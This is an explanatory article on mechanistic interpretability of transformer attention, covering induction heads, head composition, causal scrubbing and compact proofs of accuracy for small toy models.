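Choosing directions by their effect on the model's predictions avoids relying on singular values to judge importance. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave every singular direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions on a task while pushing as many weights as possible towards zero. A few directions were enough to reproduce the behaviour closely, and single heads contained several separate functions. Some directions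 remained hard to interpret, and the selection applies only to the task used in training.

Others have taken the idea beyond attention. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies it to MLP layers without training any extra model. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* instead describes a method that learns how to split the weights, using ablation (removing parts of the model to see what changes). It reports that the method produced highly interpretable parts when applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

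### Weighting the pattern by what the head moves

The tables and statistics so far come from the weights alone. An attention pattern shows where a head attends on one text, but it is misleading when the head attends by default to a token with a small value vector, because the head then moves little information. For some heads in the two-layer Anthropic model, this default token is a special marker at the start of the text, which appears as a bright column in the raw pattern.

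The value-weighted pattern, $A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$, corrects for this. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the start marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a name, whose value vector has length 5. The weighted figures are 0.09 and 0.5, so the name accounts for about 85% of the total instead of 10%. Elhage and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing the same approach slightly earlier.

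The value-vector lengths used in this correction are partly arbitrary. As with keys and queries, replacing $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves the head's function unchanged but can change the lengths of its value vectors, including their relative lengths. It is safer to use $A_{ij}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,x_j\rVert$, the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

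Even then, a vector's length doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers a given logit, and two long vectors can cancel. The relevant quantity for a single output token $c$ is $A_{ij}$ times the entry for $c$ in $W_U W_{OV}\,x_j$.

### Is attention an explanation?

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention pattern "already legible" and the OV circuit the opaque half of the head. A plot of the pattern does show which tokens a head attends to, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that explains a model's output.

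In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied attention layers on top of bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found neither consistently. For film reviews, the mean rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

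Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Finding another pattern also shows only that attention is not the sole possible explanation. And on two news datasets, fixed uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention. Models hardly needed learned attention there, so those datasets could not settle whether it explains their predictions.

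Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the LSTM's weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753, while weights from a model trained to attend differently but make similar predictions gave 0.503. On a similar task about anaemia, the two sets of weights did about equally well, at 0.931 and 0.932. So the learned weights often carried real information, but not always more than the alternative weights. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarised both papers and advised extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

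In a one-layer attention-only model, each source token contributes its attention weight times its OV entry, so the attention weights alone show how important each token is only if the OV entries are similar in size.

Alternative patterns are also easy to find. At the last token of a 2,048-token text, the head combines 2,048 value vectors into 64 numbers. Keeping those numbers fixed and the weights summing to one imposes 65 conditions, which leaves at least 1,983 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the head's output. But the QK circuit produces only one pattern for each text, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Researchers need the OV circuit to explain the output and the QK circuit to explain the pattern.

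Elhage and colleagues argue that attention patterns are straightforward to interpret when heads act in isolation, but can mislead when later heads use the output of earlier ones. By the time a later head reads the vector at "waste", it may contain information from other words. An LSTM also mixes words before the attention layer. This may be why Jain and Wallace found a correlation of about 0.65 on the same film reviews when they used a simpler encoder that handled each word separately.

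More recent work has moved from classifiers to language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes tests on models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The researchers redistributed 16–24% of the attention and then checked whether behaviour changed as predicted. They first confirmed that the attention had shifted, because a failed intervention would also leave behaviour unchanged.

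### What a figure has to state

A reader can check a figure only if its caption gives enough detail to redraw it. The caption should first give the selection rule, including whether the tokens are a random sample, the largest entries or ones the researcher picked by hand, and how many heads the researcher looked at before choosing one. It should also give any normalisation, which is essential for QK circuits because adding a constant to all of a destination's scores changes the colours but not the attention.

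Colours need a stated scale, preferably the same one in every panel. If the software rescales each panel to its own maximum, a head whose largest entry is 0.1 looks as strong as one whose largest entry is 10. Token order matters for the reasons given above. A usable caption for an invented OV circuit might read:

> This panel shows head 5 in the first layer. The columns are 30 source tokens, drawn at random from the 5,000 most frequent in the training text. The rows are the same 30 tokens as outputs, and both are sorted by frequency. Each column's mean over the full vocabulary has been subtracted. Colours run from −8 to 8 logits in all panels, with white at zero.

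An attention pattern also depends on the input text. Elhage and colleagues showed patterns for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, but warned that one passage, especially such a famous one, could not establish how a head behaves in general. They then tested the heads on random token sequences repeated three times.

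## How do heads in two layers work together?

In a one-layer model, every head reads plain token embeddings. A second-layer head reads a residual stream to which the first-layer heads have already added their outputs, so what it does can depend on what they moved. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. There are three kinds, because a head reads the stream through three matrices:

| Kind | Position where the earlier head wrote | Matrix that reads it | What changes |
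|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's destination | $W_Q$ | where the later head attends |
| K-composition | one of its sources | $W_K$ | where the later head attends |
| V-composition | one of its sources | $W_V$ | what the later head moves |

The last column follows from the split between the two circuits, since queries and keys enter only the attention score and values enter only the output.

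Two heads need not compose at all, since they can use separate parts of the stream.

### V-composition and virtual heads

Path expansion works for two layers as it did for one. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the sets of heads in the first and second layer. Multiplying out the layers gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E t_i + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E t_j + \sum_{h_1 \in H_1} \sum_{h_2 \in H_2} \sum_k \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)_{ik} W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E t_k .$$

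The direct path and the individual heads also appear in the one-layer model. The last group is new and comes from V-composition. Suppose $h_1$ moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and $h_2$ moves it from $j$ to $i$. The weight of this route is $A^{h_2}_{ij}A^{h_1}_{jk}$, and summing over every intermediate position $j$ gives the $(i,k)$ entry of the matrix product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$.

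For example, if $h_1$ at position 5 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 4, and $h_2$ at position 6 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 5, the route from position 4 to position 6 has weight $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Two heads that each attend to the previous token therefore act together like one head that attends two tokens back.

The rows of $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ still sum to one, so the product is also an attention pattern. Together with the matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$, it acts like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. A virtual head has no QK matrix of its own. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to an extra head, because their effect passes through the softmax.

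A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 virtual heads, and one with 12 such layers has 9,504, counting only those made from pairs of heads. Elhage and colleagues speculate that larger models use virtual heads for tasks too small to justify a whole head, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. They often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this.

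### What a second-layer attention score compares

The attention score of a second-layer head has its own expansion. Write $e_i = W_E t_i$ for the embedding at position $i$, and $m^h_i = \sum_k A^h_{ik} W^h_{OV} e_k$ for what first-layer head $h$ wrote there. Leaving out position vectors, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \Big(e_i + \sum_{h} m^h_i\Big)^T W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_{h} m^h_j\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four groups of terms:

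| Term | What it compares | Number with 12 first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | the present token with the source token, as in the first layer | 1 |
| $e_i^T W_{QK}\, m^h_j$ | the present token with tokens that a head moved to the source position (K-composition) | 12 |
| $(m^h_i)^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | tokens that a head moved to the present position with the source token (Q-composition) | 12 |
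| $(m^h_i)^T W_{QK}\, m^{g}_j$ | tokens that head $h$ moved to the present position with tokens that head $g$ moved to the source position (both) | 144 |

We can expand the matrix in each term into a table of tokens, as with the first-layer QK circuit. But the $m$ terms also contain the first layer's attention weights, which change from text to text. So a table can show how strongly two tokens match, but not which tokens the first layer will bring to the two positions.

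### Induction heads

In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition mainly served to build induction heads. An induction head continues a pattern "A B … A" with B. Take a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley". The circuit works in four steps:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "urs" and writes a transformed copy of its embedding into the stream.
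2. The induction head in the second layer computes its key at "ley" from that copy. The key now carries the information that the preceding token was "urs".
3. At the second "urs", the induction head computes its query from the present token. The query matches the key at "ley", so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit copies "ley", which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

The part of the score that does this is a single K-composition term. If the previous-token head is perfect, the term is

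$$t_i^T \left(W_E^T\, W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV}\, W_E\right) t_{j-1},$$

where $h_1$ is the previous-token head and $h_2$ the induction head. The matrix in brackets has to give high scores when its two tokens are the same. It compares the present token with the one *before* the source, which is why the head ends up attending one position after the earlier match.

Suppose the text is a start marker followed by A, B, C, A, and the matrix gives 6 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. At the last A, the scores for the five positions are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, so the second-layer head puts 99% of its attention on B. If the previous-token head puts only 80% of its attention on the previous token and the rest on the current one, the scores become 0, 1.2, 4.8, 0 and 1.2, and B still gets 93%. The mechanism therefore still works when the previous-token head is imprecise, which matters because the one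 in the Anthropic model also attended somewhat to the current token and to the token two back.

A one-layer head can't do this, because its key at "ley" contains no information about the token before it. The copying head described earlier makes "dog" more likely after "hot" whenever "dog" has already appeared, whereas an induction head does so when "hot dog" itself has appeared. The one-layer heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph" come closest, but only because the single token " Ralph" contains both "R" and "alph".

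When there is no earlier match, the induction heads in the Anthropic model attend to the start marker. Other induction heads match more than one preceding token, which requires more terms. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream can also use a different mechanism. A first-layer head can attend to the earlier A and copy its position to the current token, and the later head can then use Q-composition to attend to the position just after that A.

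Induction heads also complicate the debate about whether attention explains a prediction. The attention pattern correctly shows that the head copied "ley" from its earlier occurrence, but not that it attended there because of the "urs" before it. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based importance measures may also miss the role of "urs". When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key hardly affects the head's output.

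### Measuring composition

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads, and each pair can compose in three ways. To find the pairs that matter, one can multiply the matrix the earlier head uses to write by the matrix the later head uses to read. The post *formalizing composition* describes this product in terms of the subspaces that each matrix reads from and writes to, and reports that a first attempt at a formal definition was too coarse for real systems. In trained weights the product is almost never exactly zero, so one has to measure its size.

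Elhage and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For K-composition, their score is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}.$$

The Q-composition score uses the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$, and the V-composition score uses $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ instead. Even unrelated matrices score above zero. If their orientations are random in a 768-dimensional stream, the expected score is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The researchers therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

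The original diagram in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" incorrectly showed a very simple model, in which several second-layer heads had strong K-composition with one previous-token head and there was no other significant composition.

The cause was the software library's swap of $AB$ for $BA$, which preserves the non-zero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. Two vectors are enough to show it:

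$$A = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\end{bmatrix},\qquad AB = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad BA = 0 .$$

The only eigenvalue of either product is 0, so the eigenvalue identity holds. But $\lVert AB\rVert_F = 1$ and $\lVert BA\rVert_F = 0$.

K-composition was meant to be measured by the norm of $W_Q^{h_2 T} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}$. The library moved factors from one end of the product to the other and in some cases computed the norm of $W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2 T}$. This norm is large only if the earlier head reads the same directions as the later head's query and delivers them to the later head's key. An induction circuit does this, so the faulty measure detected induction but missed most other composition.

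The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. Chris Olah, who wrote the correction, acknowledged that the model has more composition than the original account suggested.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that even the correct score has weaknesses. The score gives most weight to directions with large singular values, so a few dominant directions can produce a high score while the rest hardly overlap. If a 64-dimensional head reads all its directions equally strongly, its score can't exceed 0.125, even when it reads everything the earlier head writes. The score can also change substantially when researchers preprocess the weights to simplify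 them.

Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only the subspaces. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between them, giving 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. In a two-layer attention-only model, they paired the strongest induction head with each of the two strongest previous-token heads. The projection kernel was large for both pairs, while the composition score was large for only one and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well over all pairs of heads, but hardly at all among pairs in the top 3% by either measure.

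I would not treat the projection kernel as a straight replacement, since it also has a drawback. It ignores size, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

### Three tests of the induction account

Elhage and colleagues first tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The heads still attended to the token that followed the previous copy of the current one, so they can't have merely memorised common phrases.

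The researchers then checked the weights. If the account is right, the K-composition matrix matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted every head by its two eigenvalue scores, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

The argument is not circular, even though the researchers selected these heads for their strong K-composition. They selected them only by the size of the product, without using the OV circuit, and a large matrix can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

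None of the 144 virtual heads looked important individually, but together they could still matter. In the remaining test, the researchers measured how much paths of each order lower the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The order of a path is the number of heads whose OV matrices it passes through.

Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equations, so one can't simply switch them off. The procedure instead runs the model repeatedly on the same text:

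1. Run it normally and record all attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The logits now contain only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the same fixed patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. The logits now contain the direct path and the individual heads.
4. Repeat step 3, adding the outputs just saved. In a two-layer model, this brings in the virtual heads and restores the full model.

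The difference in loss between consecutive runs gives the contribution of each order. Virtual heads had only a small effect, and individual heads in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. This result is not evidence against Q- or K-composition, because the fixed attention patterns already include their effects. An induction head counts as an individual head here, even though its attention pattern depends on a first-layer head.

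### Causal scrubbing

These tests show that the heads do induction and that the weights contain the right kind of circuit, but not how much of the heads' usefulness the circuit accounts for. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for measuring this.

A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some information doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that carry this information with activations from other inputs. It simultaneously makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

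Researchers often set a component's output to zero or to its average. *Causal scrubbing* objects in its appendix that the component may never produce its average value, so later layers may respond unpredictably. Using an activation from another text instead keeps the usual range and variation, and removes only the connection to the present text.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They evaluated the model on web text, but only at tokens where induction tends to improve on bigram statistics, and its loss was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads a different text from the rest of the model. They then scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it closed.

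The textbook account makes three claims. The induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from the previous-token head's attention to the previous token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and went on to relax the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
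| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in the third row | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| A simple rule also covers unusual behaviour by the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

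The three heads in the fifth row attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For instance, at the word "Democratic", one of them attended to all occurrences of that word. A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so every copy supplies the same value vector, and the output is the same as if the head had attended to the current token alone. Averaging a head's attention over many texts hides this pattern, because the copies occur in different places in each text.

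The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. For example, in this model's tokenization, the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I".

The fourth hypothesis has the best score, but it lets four heads behave as they normally do, so the score overstates how much it explains. The last two are more specific and score only a few points lower. Their main correction to the textbook account is that the induction heads match on several recent tokens and receive useful input from many first-layer heads.

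The percentages can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so 35% does not mean that the textbook account describes 35% of the mechanism. In later comments on the work, one of the researchers regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers.

The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as Redwood Research acknowledged. It can make a hypothesis look better than it is if the hypothesis leaves out a part of the model that suppresses the mechanism. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that it can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same output for every input. A reply to that post points out that the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis specifies their intermediate steps.

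### Refinement or unrelated behaviour?

Redwood researchers later cited these results as a sign that induction heads also do things other than induction. Olah thought the refined hypotheses described induction better and didn't reveal a collection of unrelated functions. He compared this to finding that a neuron labeled a golden retriever detector responds to floppy ears on several breeds, which means the label was wrong but the neuron still does one thing.

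He also pointed out that the 2021 paper had presented the single-term circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and had shown a head that matched longer patterns. He seems to be right on the narrow question, and the Redwood researcher he was answering conceded that the results probably did not address it. The Redwood team had not found the low score surprising either. When they asked some researchers who had written a later Anthropic paper on induction heads to guess the score, the guesses were roughly correct.

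That leaves open how much else the heads do. Olah's evidence that they mainly do induction came from informally looking at many random examples. The scrubbing experiments can't answer this question, because the team chose tokens where induction was likely to help. The hypotheses recovered less of the loss on all tokens, and the team suspected that the heads have other functions.

### Predicting failures from the circuit

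A correct account of a circuit should also predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher tested this with attention-only models of 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each training sequence was a random block of six letters repeated four times. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer with "smeared" keys, which mix in information from the previous token and so make induction possible without a second layer.

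In both models, the direct path had an eigenvalue score close to −1, so each letter strongly lowered its own logit. The researcher inferred that the models would perform poorly on blocks such as AABBCC, where letters repeat immediately, and the loss did rise, from 1.24 to 2.31 in the one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. Such blocks are valid but rare training sequences.

For an input outside the training distribution, the researcher used two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF. The attention patterns and the K-composition in the two-layer model suggested that it would go back to the first block and continue with XYZRSTXYZRST. The one-layer model should repeat the more recent block instead:

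| Continuation | One-layer loss | Two-layer loss |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both predictions were correct, though the one-layer model's preference was slight. The researcher had little confidence in the full description of the two-layer algorithm, so these results are better evidence for the part of the circuit behind the prediction than for the whole description. The two models had similar losses on ordinary test sequences, and those losses would not have revealed how sharply their outputs differ here.

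## Has any toy attention circuit been fully explained?

Elhage and colleagues left open what it would mean to understand a transformer fully. One strict standard is that an explanation should let you prove the model's accuracy with less computation than running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) applied this standard to a model that outputs the largest of a few numbers. That model's attention circuit is a good candidate for the best understood of any trained so far.

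### The largest of four numbers

The main model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layer, layer normalisation or biases. Its input is four tokens, each an integer from 0 to 63, and its output is read at the last position. The residual stream and the head both have 32 dimensions. The model has 8,320 weights, including a learned vector for each position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random seeds. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The team worked out the algorithm on one model, then used summary statistics to check it on all 151.

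They first separated the effect of tokens from the effect of positions, by adding the average position vector to every token embedding. The token part of the QK circuit is then a 64-by-64 table, and its largest singular value is about 7,800, while the second is about 13. One term of the SVD therefore describes nearly the whole table. On the destination side, the entries of this term's singular vector are all close to 1/8, so the score hardly depends on the destination token:

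$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{7800}{\sqrt{32}}\cdot\frac{1}{8}\; v_{t_j} \approx 172\, v_{t_j}$$

The source-side entries $v$ rise steadily with the number, and the score rises by about 1.24 each time the source token goes up by one. Since $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.5, each number gets about 3.5 times the attention of the number just below it. The position terms are tiny, and setting them to zero did not reduce accuracy.

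Take the input 50, 49, 10, 3:

| Token | Score relative to 50 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 49 | −1.24 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 10 | −49.6 | about 10⁻²² | 0 |
| 3 | −58.3 | about 10⁻²⁵ | 0 |

The OV circuit copies the attended tokens to the output. Its diagonal entries are on average about 21.7 logits above the others, so in this example the logit for 50 is higher than the logit for 49 by roughly $(0.78 - 0.22) \times 21.7$, or 12. The direct path's entries are only about 2.5 in size, too small to reverse that. Copying is unreliable for the numbers from 0 to about 6, but this only matters if all four tokens are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

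These figures also suggest that the model should struggle with inputs like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the attention on the three 49s adds up. If all tokens copy equally strongly, 50 wins only if it gets more than three times the attention of a single 49, so the score has to rise by more than $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ per step. The learned rise is 1.24, only slightly more. It gives 50 a weight of 0.54 against 0.46 for the three 49s together. The resulting lead is about 1.5 logits, small enough that the direct path could change which token wins.

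### From an interpretation to a proof

Each proof combines a calculation with a general mathematical argument. The calculation takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the interpretation is mistaken, though it may be weak.

Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Without any computation, you can conclude only that the accuracy is at least zero. An interpretation is useful if it gives a high lower bound on accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

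The first saving comes from the division into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path. Let $D$ stand for the direct path's logits at the last position, and leave positions aside. The lead of the correct answer 50 over a rival $c$, multiplied by the softmax's denominator $Z$, is

$$Z\,(\ell_{50} - \ell_c) = \sum_j e^{s_j}\Big(\mathrm{OV}[50,t_j] - \mathrm{OV}[c,t_j] + D_{50} - D_c\Big).$$

This is a sum of separate contributions, one from each source token. In the input 50, 49, 10, 3, replacing both middle tokens with whichever of the two contributes less can only lower the sum. So if the model is right on 50, 49, 49, 3 and on 50, 10, 10, 3, it must also be right on 50, 49, 10, 3.

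Checking inputs with at most three different tokens (the maximum, the last token and one other) is therefore enough. The calculation assumes the worst order of the tokens to allow for the small position effects. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 95.3% with about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

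A calculation that takes less than cubic time can't go through every triple of tokens, so it has to use the specific algorithm the model uses. Attention hardly depends on the last token and falls steeply for smaller numbers, so the calculation can group all sufficiently small tokens and assume the worst OV effect among them. It can also bound the direct path separately, using its worst value over all last tokens.

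Separate worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose two terms both depend on a token $y$. The first is 0 or 10, and the second is 10 when the first is 0 and 0 when the first is 10. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of the second term, for each value of $y$, into the first term before minimising. In the example this recovers the full 10, and in the actual proofs it doubled the certified accuracy:

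| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank QK table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank direct path and only a crude error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The figures are averages over the 151 models. The team compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic, and validated the technique on another 604 models with other input lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs reduce the QK table to a single term. Their bounds were tighter for models whose first singular value was larger relative to the second, so a more accurate interpretation gave a better bound for the same effort.

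### Why small residues add up

The true accuracy hardly changes between these proofs, so the fall in proven accuracy from 99.9% to 70% reflects what the interpretation leaves out. Causal scrubbing measures the average effect of such gaps, but a proof must use the worst values the unexplained parts could take.

The worst case can be far larger than the typical case even for a simple sum. If 64 numbers are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their sum is typically about 0.8 in size, but it can reach 6.4. Multiplying matrices widens the gap. When Gross and colleagues approximated the factors of the QK circuit separately, each error was small, but the guaranteed bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual value. For one product of four matrices, the exact figure is about 1.8, while bounding it factor by factor gives about 97. The resulting accuracy bound was worthless. The team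 suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a better interpretation would not help.

The OV circuit was hard to explain for a different reason. A perfect copying table for 64 tokens has rank 64, but everything passes through 32 dimensions, so the head can only approximate one. The team could describe the result, a large diagonal, but did not understand how the weights produce it, so they had to multiply out the matrices in their proofs.

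They also counted how many free numbers remain once you accept a proof's assumptions about the model's structure. Brute force treats the model as a lookup table of $2^{30}$ logits. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ numbers, mostly the entries of three 64-by-64 tables, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$. The model has 8,320 weights, or about $2^{13}$, so even the most compact interpretation needs roughly half as many numbers as the model has weights. I think the algorithm is fully explained but the weights are only partly explained.

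Later researchers used proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for these networks, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. They could get no useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone. That counts against those explanations but doesn't refute them, since a cleverer proof might exist.

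The method has not yet moved far beyond small models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is that someone must write a proof by hand for every model and task. It outlines how one could, in principle, build the proof from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe activations using a shared set of features. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 40, 2025), Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise that makes bounds loose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original project, argued in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, though it valued the work as a step towards alternatives.

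An explanation can also be judged by standards other than a proof of accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, but these proofs cover only the model's final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) instead proposed axioms that require an interpretation to approximate the network part by part. They applied these axioms to a transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of either-or conditions can all hold at once.

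### Finding the name that does not repeat

Adhikari's name-completion model is even smaller than the max-of-four model. Each input is a start marker, two names, one of those names again, and an end marker. The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Training covered every possible input, so the two-head model's perfect accuracy involves no generalisation to new ones.

A single head that treats all names alike cannot always rank the correct name first. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be its attention weights on the three name positions. To rank the answer above names that are absent from the input, the head must increase the logits of the names it attends to. When the third name repeats the second, the first name is correct, and it ranks highest only if $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$. When the third name repeats the first, the second name is correct, and it ranks highest only if $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$.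 Adding the two conditions gives $0 > 2a_3$, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative. The best the head can do is a tie, with equal weights on the first two names and none on the third, which explains the even split in the trained one-head model.

A second head removes the obstacle because it can subtract a name. In a hand-built solution, the first head could add both names from the first clause, and the second could attend to the repeated name and subtract it. Adhikari found a similar pattern. When projected onto the name embeddings, the first head's output lay mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect names, and the second head's lay mostly along the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs reinforces the correct name and largely cancels the incorrect one.

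Two further checks supported these roles. Adhikari replaced all six name embeddings with their average, which made the names indistinguishable. The first head's attention pattern stayed the same, so this pattern depends on position. The second head then attended mainly to the position of the repeated name. The eigenvalues of the OV circuits were also consistent with these roles, since the first head's circuit copies and half of the second head's eigenvalues have negative real parts. A model trained without position vectors reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads did not specialise.

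Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the repeated name's last occurrence and also finds the name that does not repeat. This claim needs qualifying. The end marker is always the destination, so in a first-layer head each source's score depends only on its own token and position. For a given pair of names in the first clause, the ratio of attention between them is therefore the same whichever one repeats.

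Averaging over names can still make a head appear to detect repetition. Suppose name X always has an exponential of 4 and name Y an exponential of 1. The weights are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44 for the order X, Y, X, and 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17 for Y, X, Y. The averages are 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31, so the head appears to attend more to the middle name, which does not repeat. If the published patterns for the two word orders are averages over names, they may show this effect instead of a head that detects repetition.

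Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. In the first layer, the repeated name's last position attends more to the name that does not repeat, and the second-layer head can then read the answer from that position. To measure composition, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key or value input. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. By these figures, V-composition matters almost as much as Q-composition and far more than K-composition, although the abstract describes the composition as working mainly through query-key interactions.

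### Circuits that learn from the context

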